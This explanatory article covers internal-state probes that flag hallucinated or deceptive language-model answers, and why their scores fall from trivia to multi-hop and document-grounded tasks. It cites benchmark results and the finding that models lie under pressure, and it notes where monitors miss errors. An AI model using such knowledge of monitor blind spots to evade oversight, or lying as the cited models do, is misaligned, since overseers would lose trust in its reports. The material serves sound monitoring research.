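# Why internal-state monitors score well on trivia and worse on multi-hop and enterprise tasks

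## What an internal-state monitor is and how it is scored

An internal-state monitor is a program that estimates whether a language model's output is wrong or deceptive, using the numbers the model computes while producing it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent text that is false or has no support in the documents the user supplied. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination. Checking every answer against outside sources is slow, and often no source exists. A trained monitor needs no answer key and adds very little computation.

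These monitors often separate wrong answers from right ones well on trivia questions, but few organisations deploy a language model to answer trivia. The monitors' scores tend to fall on questions that chain several facts together and on answers drawn from an organisation's own documents.

### From a question to a flag

Suppose a model is asked the quiz question "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?" and writes "The battle took place in Libya." The correct answer is Egypt.

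Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer updates the vector using information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studies two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. In these models, an eight-token answer produces 256 hidden states, or about a million numbers.

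A simple monitor needs one vector of fixed length, so its designer has to discard most of this data. One option is to pick a layer and keep only the last token's hidden state, which can carry information about the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the hidden state at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the vectors sometimes grouped by that word, so that all the statements ending in "China" were together whether true or false. The other common option, called pooling, is to average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, but this works less well on long texts. Designers choose the layer by trial and error. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from layer 20 in one model and layer 16 in the other.

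The chosen vector then goes to a probe, a small classifier that someone has trained on hidden states while leaving the language model itself unchanged. The usual probe is linear:

risk score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h) and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ, maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. If the total for the Libya answer is 1.4, the risk score is 0.80; a total of zero would give 0.5. The monitor flags answers that score above a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it flags this one.

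To find w and b, the designer collects answers labelled y = 1 for wrong and y = 0 for correct. The standard method, logistic regression, chooses w and b to minimise the average of −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], where s is the risk score. This penalty grows steeply as a wrong answer's score approaches 0 or a correct answer's score approaches 1. A cruder method sets w to the average hidden state of the wrong answers minus the average for the correct ones. Many papers score truth instead of risk, which only reverses the scale.

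### Other signals

Some monitors use internal signals other than hidden states, such as attention weights, which set how much each token draws on each earlier token, or the outputs of attention heads, the components that apply those weights. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate probe on each of the 1,024 heads in a 32-layer model, kept the few heads whose probes scored best, and joined those heads' outputs into one vector for a final probe. In their comparison, probes on attention-head outputs outperformed probes on hidden states.

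All of these monitors are white-box, meaning they need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial service usually lack. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, separates them from two groups that need less access. Gray-box detectors use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Black-box detectors use only text, and a typical one collects several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree.

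Token probability can help indicate whether a sentence is true, but it also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, a model assigned "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". Their probe gave the false sentence a 3% chance of being true and the true one 90%. This example somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because short answers to the same question differ much less in length and vocabulary than these two sentences do.

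### Mistakes and lies

The same false statement from a model can be an honest mistake or a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two using the model's belief, defined as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to mislead. An inaccuracy is a false belief, while a lie is a statement that differs from the belief and is made with the intent that the reader accept it. Suppose a model falsely states that a battle took place in Libya. It is mistaken if it also answers "Libya" to a neutral question, and lying if it answers "Egypt" to the neutral question but "Libya" when a prompt rewards the falsehood.

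To measure this, Ren and colleagues pressured each model to misstate a fact, then asked about the same fact three times without pressure and compared the answers. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), so a test of factual accuracy is a poor substitute for a test of honesty.

An error monitor should flag false or unsupported answers, whatever their cause. A deception monitor should flag answers meant to mislead, but not honest mistakes. A model that lies about a false belief may accidentally say something true, and only the deception monitor should flag that answer. The two monitors also need different training labels. An answer key is enough to label errors, but labeling deception requires evidence of what the model would have said without the pressure.

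Many wrong answers fit neither category neatly because the model has no settled belief. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is more likely to be made up than to come from a false belief. If so, a probe trained on trivia could score well by detecting guesswork, but this would not help it catch errors the model confidently believes.

### Scoring a monitor

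Suppose a monitor scores ten answers, four of them wrong. Sorted by risk score, the invented results look like this:

| Risk score | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags three of the four wrong answers and two of the six right ones. Its recall (the share of real errors it catches) is therefore 75%, and its false-alarm rate is 33%. The operator can change the threshold to be more or less cautious without changing the monitor itself. Raising it to 0.8 removes the false alarms but lowers recall to 50%. Lowering it to 0.3 catches every error but also flags half the correct answers.

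Most papers report AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. The four wrong and six right answers make 24 such pairs. The wrong answers at 0.92 and 0.85 each outscore all six right answers, the one at 0.64 outscores five, and the one at 0.33 outscores three. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve plots recall against false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs, with ties counting half.

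AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table leaves it at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 then flags nothing. A monitor can therefore rank answers well and still have badly calibrated scores. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* that answers given a calibrated confidence of 80% should be right 80% of the time.

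Azaria and Mitchell ran into this problem when they tested their probe on 245 sentences that one of the models had written. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.76, but with the threshold at 0.5 the probe classified only 64% of the sentences correctly, because it rated too many of them as true. They used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. The fix was easy, but it required labelled examples of the text the monitor would be used on.

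### Where the probes came from

SAPLMA, a probe that Azaria and Mitchell first posted in April 2023, was an early and influential internal-state monitor. They observed that a model commits to each word before generating the next. "Pluto is the smallest", for example, is hard to complete correctly, and GPT-4 continued it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. They reasoned that the hidden states might indicate that the statement was false even though the model wrote it.

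To test the idea, they built 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by swapping entries in tables, which changed hydrogen's atomic number from 1 to 34, for example. They trained a small neural network, which is more flexible than the linear formula above, on five topics and tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy was 71% with one model and 83% with the other, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also varied a lot by topic. With the better model, it was 92% for cities and 69% for chemical elements. SAPLMA is an error monitor, despite the "lying" in the paper's title, because the labels recorded only whether a statement was true.

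Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that in the larger models they studied, true and false statements separated along a straight line through the space of hidden states. A linear probe can use this "truth direction" as its w. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Adding the direction to the hidden states of a false statement also pushed the model towards labelling it true, which suggests that the model uses the direction. However, they tested only short, uncontroversial statements and explicitly left out question answering and deception.

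Early on, other researchers found that SAPLMA failed on statements containing the word "not", according to Marks and Tegmark. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a popular truthfulness dataset. It reached 82% accuracy on new examples from that dataset but averaged 54%, barely above guessing, on eight datasets it had not trained on. Training on a more varied set of over 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%.

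SAPLMA remains a respectable baseline. In the 2026 OpenHalDet tests, Li and colleagues measured its average AUROC on question answering at between 0.74 and 0.81 across four newer models. These tests were in-domain, meaning that the training and test examples came from the same dataset. But access to internals doesn't guarantee a good score. On Qwen3-8B, one of the four models, white-box detectors averaged 0.650 over all tasks, gray-box detectors 0.646, and black-box detectors 0.606.

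### The questions in the tests

The El Alamein question comes from *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a collection of 95,000 questions and answers written by trivia enthusiasts. The answers are short and easy to check; in a sample of 200, 93% were the titles of Wikipedia articles.

PopQA covers long-tail facts, which appear rarely in a model's training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced it as a set of 14,000 questions generated from the Wikidata database, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how obscure each subject is. The best GPT-3 model in that study answered only 19% of the 4,000 most obscure questions correctly.

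Multi-hop questions require combining two or more facts. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) explains its 113,000 questions with the example "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" Answering it means first identifying Thom Yorke, whom the question never names, and then finding his birth date. Yorke is the bridge entity, the link between the two steps.

Some HotpotQA questions have a shortcut. One asks about an author's famous satirical novel, but a model can answer without working out who the author is, because the accompanying text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue*, a set of 25,000 questions of two to four steps, and filtered out those with shortcuts that their test models could exploit. To answer "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", a model has to find that he died in Belfast,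 that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, gets all three right only 73% of the time.

Document-grounded tests come closest to ordinary office use because the model has to answer from texts supplied with the question. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses from six models, in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. According to the source in one example, 3D ultrasounds are best performed between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. The annotators also marked statements that might well be true but had no basis in the source, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. A true statement that would be correct on TriviaQA can therefore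 count as a hallucination in RAGTruth.

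## How scores differ between trivia, multi-hop questions and other tasks

A monitor can do badly on multi-hop questions for two reasons. Its probe may have been trained only on trivia, in which case better training data might fix the problem. Or the probe may fail even after training on labelled multi-hop answers, which would be harder to fix. In-domain tests, which train and test a probe on the same dataset, check for the second problem.

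Comparing in-domain scores from different papers is risky, though. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.62 for SAPLMA on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.83 for nominally the same probe, dataset and model. That difference is as large as most estimates of the gap between trivia and multi-hop questions, so useful comparisons have to come from within a single study.

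### Seventeen datasets under one set of rules

OpenHalDet is the broadest such study. Li and colleagues had four main models answer questions from 17 public datasets. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to compare each answer with reference answers and label it correct or hallucinated, and they dropped the cases where a model declined to answer. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They tested all the detectors on the same answers and labels.

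These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | TriviaQA | SQuAD v2 | HotpotQA | RAGTruth | XSum | xLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| MIND | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| SEP | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| PRISM | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Perplexity | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
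| SelfCheck-NLI | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

SQuAD v2 tests reading comprehension, XSum tests summarizing a document in one sentence, and xLAM tests calling a software tool. The first four detectors are probes trained on labelled answers from the dataset in each column, and they differ mainly in which hidden states they use. The last two don't use hidden states. Perplexity is high when the model assigned low probabilities to its own words. SelfCheck-NLI collects five more answers to the same question and uses a second language model to check whether they contradict the first.

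All four probes score lower on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA. Given one right and one wrong answer, SAPLMA ranks them in the wrong order about 8% of the time on TriviaQA and 28% of the time on HotpotQA. Scores are even lower on summaries, where the best XSum score for any detector on any of the four models was 0.70.

The drop is similar with Qwen3-14B, from 0.87 to 0.70 for SAPLMA. With Llama-3.2-3B, SAPLMA drops only from 0.83 to 0.78, with a small gap between the 95% confidence intervals. SAPLMA rises from 0.85 to 0.95 with Qwen3-8B, but that model's HotpotQA test looks far too small to trust. Every score on it is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that there were only 64 or 128 pairs of wrong and right answers to compare. The HotpotQA test for Llama-3.2-3B had 996 answers. Li and colleagues also tested a 70B model on seven datasets, but not on HotpotQA, RAGTruth or XSum.

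The lower scores are also slightly inflated, because Li and colleagues looked at the test results before deciding which end of each detector's scale meant "risky". A detector that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.40, would therefore appear in their table as 0.60.

A monitor's trivia score is a poor guide to its performance on many other tasks, not just multi-hop questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA had its second-highest score of the 17 datasets on TriviaQA, behind only tool calls. HotpotQA came thirteenth, about level with multiple-choice common-sense questions (0.72) and above multilingual reading comprehension (0.68) and a set of short Python exercises (0.61).

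### Detectors that don't use internals

Perplexity and SelfCheck-NLI fall further than the probes, from above 0.9 on TriviaQA to 0.64 on HotpotQA. With Llama-3.1-8B, 15 of the 17 detector variants in OpenHalDet score lower on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, and the two that score higher were below 0.60 on TriviaQA. The average score drops from 0.84 to 0.59 for black-box detectors, from 0.79 to 0.61 for gray-box detectors, and from 0.76 to 0.66 for white-box detectors.

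So a good part of the gap comes from the task. On HotpotQA, right and wrong answers look about equally confident, either because the wrong ones look confident or because the right ones look uncertain. This similarity appears in the token probabilities and repeated answers as well as in the hidden states. Labelling could also contribute. If GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes when it judges HotpotQA answers, every detector's score will be lower.

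With this model, access to internals helps more on the harder questions. SelfCheck-NLI, which doesn't use internals, matches the best probe on TriviaQA, but on HotpotQA PRISM scores 0.80 and no method without access to internals scores above 0.64. This advantage mostly doesn't hold with other models, which weakens the case for internal-state monitors. With Llama-3.2-3B, the best probe scores 0.78 on HotpotQA, while asking the model to grade its own answer scores 0.75. With Qwen3-14B, the best probe and asking the model how confident it is both score 0.74.

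The comparison is also uneven because the probes were trained on labelled HotpotQA answers, while perplexity and SelfCheck-NLI had no training. EigenScore, a white-box detector that also needs no training, fell from 0.73 to 0.56, much like the untrained detectors that don't use internal states. A fairer test would include a text-only classifier trained on the same labels, but OpenHalDet doesn't have one.

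### Supplied passages and extra steps

In OpenHalDet, HotpotQA questions come with several passages of text, while TriviaQA questions come with none. HotpotQA therefore differs from TriviaQA both in giving the model documents to read and in requiring it to combine facts from them.

SQuAD v2 helps separate the effect of supplied text from that of multi-hop reasoning, because it supplies a passage but isn't designed to test multi-hop reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scores 0.89 on SQuAD v2, close to its trivia score and well above its 0.72 on HotpotQA. With Qwen3-14B, it scores 0.84 on SQuAD v2 and 0.70 on HotpotQA. Supplying text seems to lower the probe's score only slightly by itself. However, these scores don't isolate the effect of an extra reasoning step, because HotpotQA prompts also contain more passages, and SQuAD v2 includes unanswerable questions, which may produce errors that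 are easy to detect.

Arithmetic problems also need several steps, and the evidence is mixed on whether detectors score worse on them. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, SAPLMA scores between 0.81 and 0.83 with three of the OpenHalDet models but only 0.60 with Qwen3-14B. The drop is clearer in the 2025 paper on structured reasoning consistency, which used Qwen2.5-7B. There, HaloScope, another white-box detector, dropped from 0.82 on TriviaQA to 0.70 on GSM8K, and SelfCheckGPT, which uses only text, dropped from 0.75 to 0.68.

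*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite, with higher scores on maths than on trivia. Across two models, probes trained separately for each task scored 0.92 and 0.95 on a maths dataset, and 0.85 and 0.83 on TriviaQA. The researchers took the hidden state at the exact words of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. When they used the last token of the response instead, the maths scores fell to 0.74 and 0.82.

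Some of a task's apparent difficulty can therefore come from where the monitor reads the hidden states. OpenHalDet pools them by default, which could dilute the signal from a single false phrase in a long response. This dilution might explain part of the poor result on RAGTruth, but it is a less convincing explanation for HotpotQA, where the answers are usually short.

### Tool calls and long answers

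Internal-state monitors do well on some tasks that are much closer to office work than trivia is. In the xLAM test, the model reads a user's request and a list of software tools, picks a tool and writes the exact call. SAPLMA scored between 0.86 and 0.93 across the four main OpenHalDet models, while perplexity scored between 0.66 and 0.83. This is the benchmark's best evidence that hidden states can add something useful outside trivia.

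For long answers, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained monitors to score every token and flag fabricated names, dates and citations as the model writes them. They tested an ordinary linear probe and a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the language model's own layers. The LoRA version alters the model it monitors, so it isn't strictly a probe.

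Their results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Measure | TriviaQA | LongFact | HealthBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, AUROC | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe, AUROC | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| LoRA probe, recall at 10% false alarms | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

LongFact questions require long, detailed factual answers, HealthBench covers medical questions, and MATH contains math problems. The monitors were trained on LongFact-style answers and trivia but not on HealthBench or MATH, so the last two columns test transfer.

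Perplexity's score again drops more than the linear probe's when the answers get longer. Even a modest drop in a probe's AUROC can mean many more missed errors. At the same false-alarm rate, the LoRA probe misses 5% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA and 28% of the fabricated details on LongFact.

If a long answer contains 50 names, dates and citations, and five are fabricated, the monitor would catch three or four of the five at the LongFact rates. It would also flag four or five genuine ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider recall of about 70% too low for production use. They didn't design the monitor to catch answers that contradict a supplied document, or false claims that connect two real entities, and both kinds of error matter in office work.

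Other methods also do well on long answers. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band et al., 2025) tested models of up to 405B parameters and found that a lightweight probe using a single answer performed about as well as compute-intensive methods that compare many answers.

### Studies that find a different pattern

In the TriLens tests, detectors scored higher on multi-hop questions than on trivia. TriLens converts the internal signals at each layer into a probability for every possible next word, then measures how spread out those probabilities are. A wide spread suggests that the model hasn't settled on an answer. Yang and colleagues used this measure to train a detector for each dataset. With Llama-3-8B, the detector scored 0.94 on HotpotQA, which has multi-hop questions, and 0.89 on TriviaQA, which has trivia. Scores were also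 higher on HotpotQA with the other two models.

*ICR Probe* (2025) reports a similar result for its own detector, which scored higher on HotpotQA with all three model families it covers. However, the two papers aren't fully independent. The four ICR Probe scores for Gemma-2 are identical in both to four decimal places.

The way Yang and colleagues prepared their data may explain much of the reversal. Their models processed ready-made question-and-answer texts, half with wrong answers, and the paper doesn't specify where the wrong HotpotQA and TriviaQA answers came from. A wrong answer that the model didn't write may clash with the supplied passages in a way that its own mistake doesn't. ICR Probe scored 0.79 on HotpotQA in these tests with Llama-3-8B, but only 0.58 in OpenHalDet, where the closely related Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own answers. Differences in how the two teams implemented the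 detector could account for some of that gap. The OpenHalDet setup is still more relevant for a monitor that will check a model's own output.

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the more familiar ordering, with their detector scoring highest on TriviaQA for each of three models. The detector was a small neural network that took hidden states from intermediate layers as input, and the models had no documents to consult. The study's closest match to a multi-hop dataset is MMLU-Pro, a set of professional and academic multiple-choice questions that often need several steps. With Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on MMLU-Pro.

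The drop was larger with the other two models, at 0.11 and 0.13, but they answered only 15% and 27% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, which left the detector few right answers to learn from. With two of the three models, the detector's score fell more than that of semantic entropy, a method that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. This suggests that the task alone does not explain the drop.

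### Stand-ins for private documents

None of these studies tested a monitor on an organisation's private documents. RAGTruth is the usual substitute, but researchers disagree about how well monitors do even on that benchmark.

In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA's AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.70 and 0.78 across the four main models. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods, including SAPLMA, and all of them scored between 0.43 and 0.57, indistinguishable from guessing. This part of the study used a single 70B model and a sample of 500 answers, 153 of them hallucinated. Only a fifth of the answers were used for testing, about 30 hallucinated and 70 correct. With a test set that small, luck alone can move an AUROC by about 0.12 in either direction, so the test could easily miss a weak signal.

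The OpenHalDet result is stronger evidence because it held across four models, but it isn't decisive. Its labels came from GPT-4o-mini, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used expert annotations, and a probe might partly learn which phrasings GPT-4o-mini tends to flag. In the PARALLAX tests, SAPLMA failed in some cases but reached 0.91 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains.

In the medical and legal datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A baseline that only compares the wording of the two answers, with no access to the model, scored 0.89 on the legal dataset and 0.71 on the medical one. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can detect errors in a lawyer's or a doctor's files.

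RAGTruth avoids that flaw, but *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes other limits. The dataset is public and older than the four models in that study, so the models may have been trained on it. The training and test answers also follow the same annotation rules, so a probe could score well by learning those rules rather than whether the source supports the answer. A company's contracts and support tickets are mostly absent from a model's training data, and its staff may use different criteria to decide whether a claim is supported.

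## What a probe detects when a model recalls a fact

The labels used to train a probe record only whether each answer was right or wrong, so the probe can pick up anything in the hidden states that tends to accompany right answers, even if it has nothing to do with truth. On trivia, an obvious candidate is whether the model recalls anything about the subject of the question, since a model that does is much more likely to answer correctly. A probe that detected only this recall would fail whenever the model recalled something about the subject but still answered incorrectly.

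### Recall in three steps

In 2023, Geva and colleagues described how a language model completes a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". In the early layers, the model adds information about Obama to the hidden states of the name's tokens. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "of", where the model predicts the next word. The upper layers then extract his birthplace, and the model writes "Honolulu".

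A chat version of Mistral-7B settles on its answer late in its 32 layers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) converted the hidden state at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, using answers the model gave confidently. On average, the token the model finally chose ranked first from layer 27 onward when the answer was correct and from layer 28 onward when it was wrong.

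None of the three steps checks whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in training text. A model can use that link to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the paper counts as correct, and to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong. (Obama taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the example would also work with "worked in the city of".) In both cases the model has plenty of information about Obama, moves it to the last token and extracts a city.

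Given the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with no information about Johnston may write "Portland" because it is a plausible city.

### Sorting errors by their cause

Cheang and colleagues tested this idea on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used facts about people from Wikidata to write 12,293 prompts, each asking for someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The city prompts above are illustrations and weren't part of the test.

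To find out whether an answer depended on the subject, the researchers ran the prompt again while blocking attention to the subject's tokens. If the model's predictions barely changed, it had made little use of the name. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x) / M(x)]

P gives the probability of each possible next token before attention is blocked, and Q gives it afterwards. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a model gives "Honolulu" a probability of 90% and a single alternative 10%. If blocking attention swaps those probabilities, the divergence is 0.53. If it only lowers "Honolulu" to 80%, the divergence is 0.01.

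The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold. They called wrong answers above it associated errors, meaning that a strong but misleading link to the subject had produced them, and called the rest unassociated errors.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

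Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's wrong answers and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend heavily on the threshold, which is strict. An error counts as associated only if it relies on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so the unassociated group probably includes some errors that relied moderately on the subject.

### Differences in the hidden states

In LLaMA, the hidden states at the subject's tokens had about the same average length, or norm, for associated errors as for correct answers. For unassociated errors, they were about 5% shorter in layers 10 to 15. Cheang and colleagues suggest this is because the names were unfamiliar, since earlier research found that names seen more often in training tend to produce longer vectors.

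The difference is clearer at the last token. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. In the early layers, the average similarity between last-token vectors within each group of answers was about 0.9. By layer 25 it had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors, because each last token had received information about a different person. For unassociated errors it dropped only to about 0.5, because the model had little information about the subject to add and the vectors stayed close to what the shared wording of the prompts had produced.

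As a result, unassociated errors form a cluster that a linear probe can easily find, while associated errors are scattered among the correct answers. A standard measure of separation, near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for cleanly separated ones, was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers, but only 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers.

This result is partly circular. The researchers sorted the errors by how much they depended on attention to the subject, so associated errors were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. As another check, they corrupted the hidden states at the subject's tokens and at the last token. This also affected correct answers and associated errors similarly, and affected unassociated errors much less.

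### How well detectors separate each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. They tested each detector on 200 more of each, and repeated the process with five random splits. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
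| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last-token probe did about as well on Mistral's unassociated errors (0.92) but worse on its associated ones (0.63). Comparing repeated answers to the same prompt gave a similar split on LLaMA, with 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones.

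The page-view result is the most informative about what these probes detect. The number of visits to a person's Wikipedia page contains no information about the model or its answer, yet it separates unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the probes do. Most of the probes' success on these errors could therefore come from detecting whether the model has learned about the person.

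On associated errors, page views and answer probability are no better than guessing. The last-token probe still reaches 0.69, so hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond whether the model is recalling something, but not enough to be very useful. At a threshold of 0.5, detection caught 60% of associated errors with a false-alarm rate of 32%, compared with 87% of unassociated errors with a false-alarm rate of under 8%.

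A single overall score can hide this weakness. If one probe matched both last-token scores, its AUROC on LLaMA's actual mix of errors would be 0.89. That figure is probably too high, because adding associated errors to the training data lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

Cheang and colleagues found the same divide when they fine-tuned LLaMA to decline questions instead of answering wrongly. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

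These results support the view that a probe trained on simple factual questions mostly detects recall. But a probe with more training data or a better choice of layer might score above 0.69 on associated errors. The last-token probe used only the final layer, whereas Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from earlier layers.

### Rare subjects

It is tempting to conclude that monitors are weak on long-tail facts. For questions about obscure people, the evidence from Cheang and colleagues points the other way. They divided the subjects into three bands by page views and found these shares for LLaMA:

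| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Nearly all the model's errors about rare subjects are the kind that is easier to detect. Among the best-known subjects, 29% of the errors are associated errors, which are harder to detect. A monitor may therefore miss a larger share of the errors about famous subjects, even though the model is wrong much more often about rare ones.

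However, the 0.93 for unassociated errors comes from comparing them with all correct answers, most of which probably concern well-known people. If correct answers about obscure people also look unfamiliar, a monitor that detects familiarity will flag them too. Such a monitor can score well on a mixed test because it distinguishes obscure subjects from famous ones, but it would be poor at distinguishing correct answers from errors when the subjects are all obscure.

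There are reasons to expect either result. A model that has memorised an obscure person's date of birth must have stored something about that person, so its answer should look like recall. But a correct guess should look like any other guess, and a weakly memorised fact might too. Scoring a monitor separately within each popularity band would show which result holds, but Cheang and colleagues didn't do this.

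*SpanUQ* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its probe, trained on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, rates individual claims within a response. The probe's overall AUROC was 0.939, and *SpanUQ* reports that the probe outperformed other detectors across bands of subject popularity. This suggests that the signal doesn't come only from the contrast between famous and obscure subjects.

But the labels in that test measure how consistently the model makes a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. The researchers generated 20 more responses to each prompt and recorded how often they contradicted the original claim. Human annotators agreed with the resulting labels 89% of the time, but 22% of the claims labelled as highly uncertain were true. The method also can't identify a false claim that the model repeats every time. At most, the result suggests that the probe can predict when a model will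 contradict itself about a rare subject.

Page views are also an imperfect measure of what a model has seen. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that 22 models assigned to each name and found an average rank correlation of 0.70. Some names with few page views are therefore familiar to a model, and some with many are unfamiliar.

Popularity can still help detect wrong answers. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), combining a popularity measure with the model's own confidence raised the AUROC for this task from 0.840 to 0.877. An organisation could try recording how often its customers or products appear in public sources, although many would not appear at all.

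"Long tail" also covers much more than obscure people. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition of the term. They include rare diseases, local laws, languages with little text online, and events after a model's training ended. Results for parents, spouses and birth dates may not hold for these topics.

A fact can also be rare even when its subject is famous. A model may store a great deal of information about Obama but not the name of a particular great-grandparent. A question about that name gives the model many strong links to draw on and no correct answer to extract, which seems likely to produce associated errors. If so, monitors would be weakest on obscure facts about familiar subjects, but none of these studies tests that directly.

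### Signals from the question and from the answer

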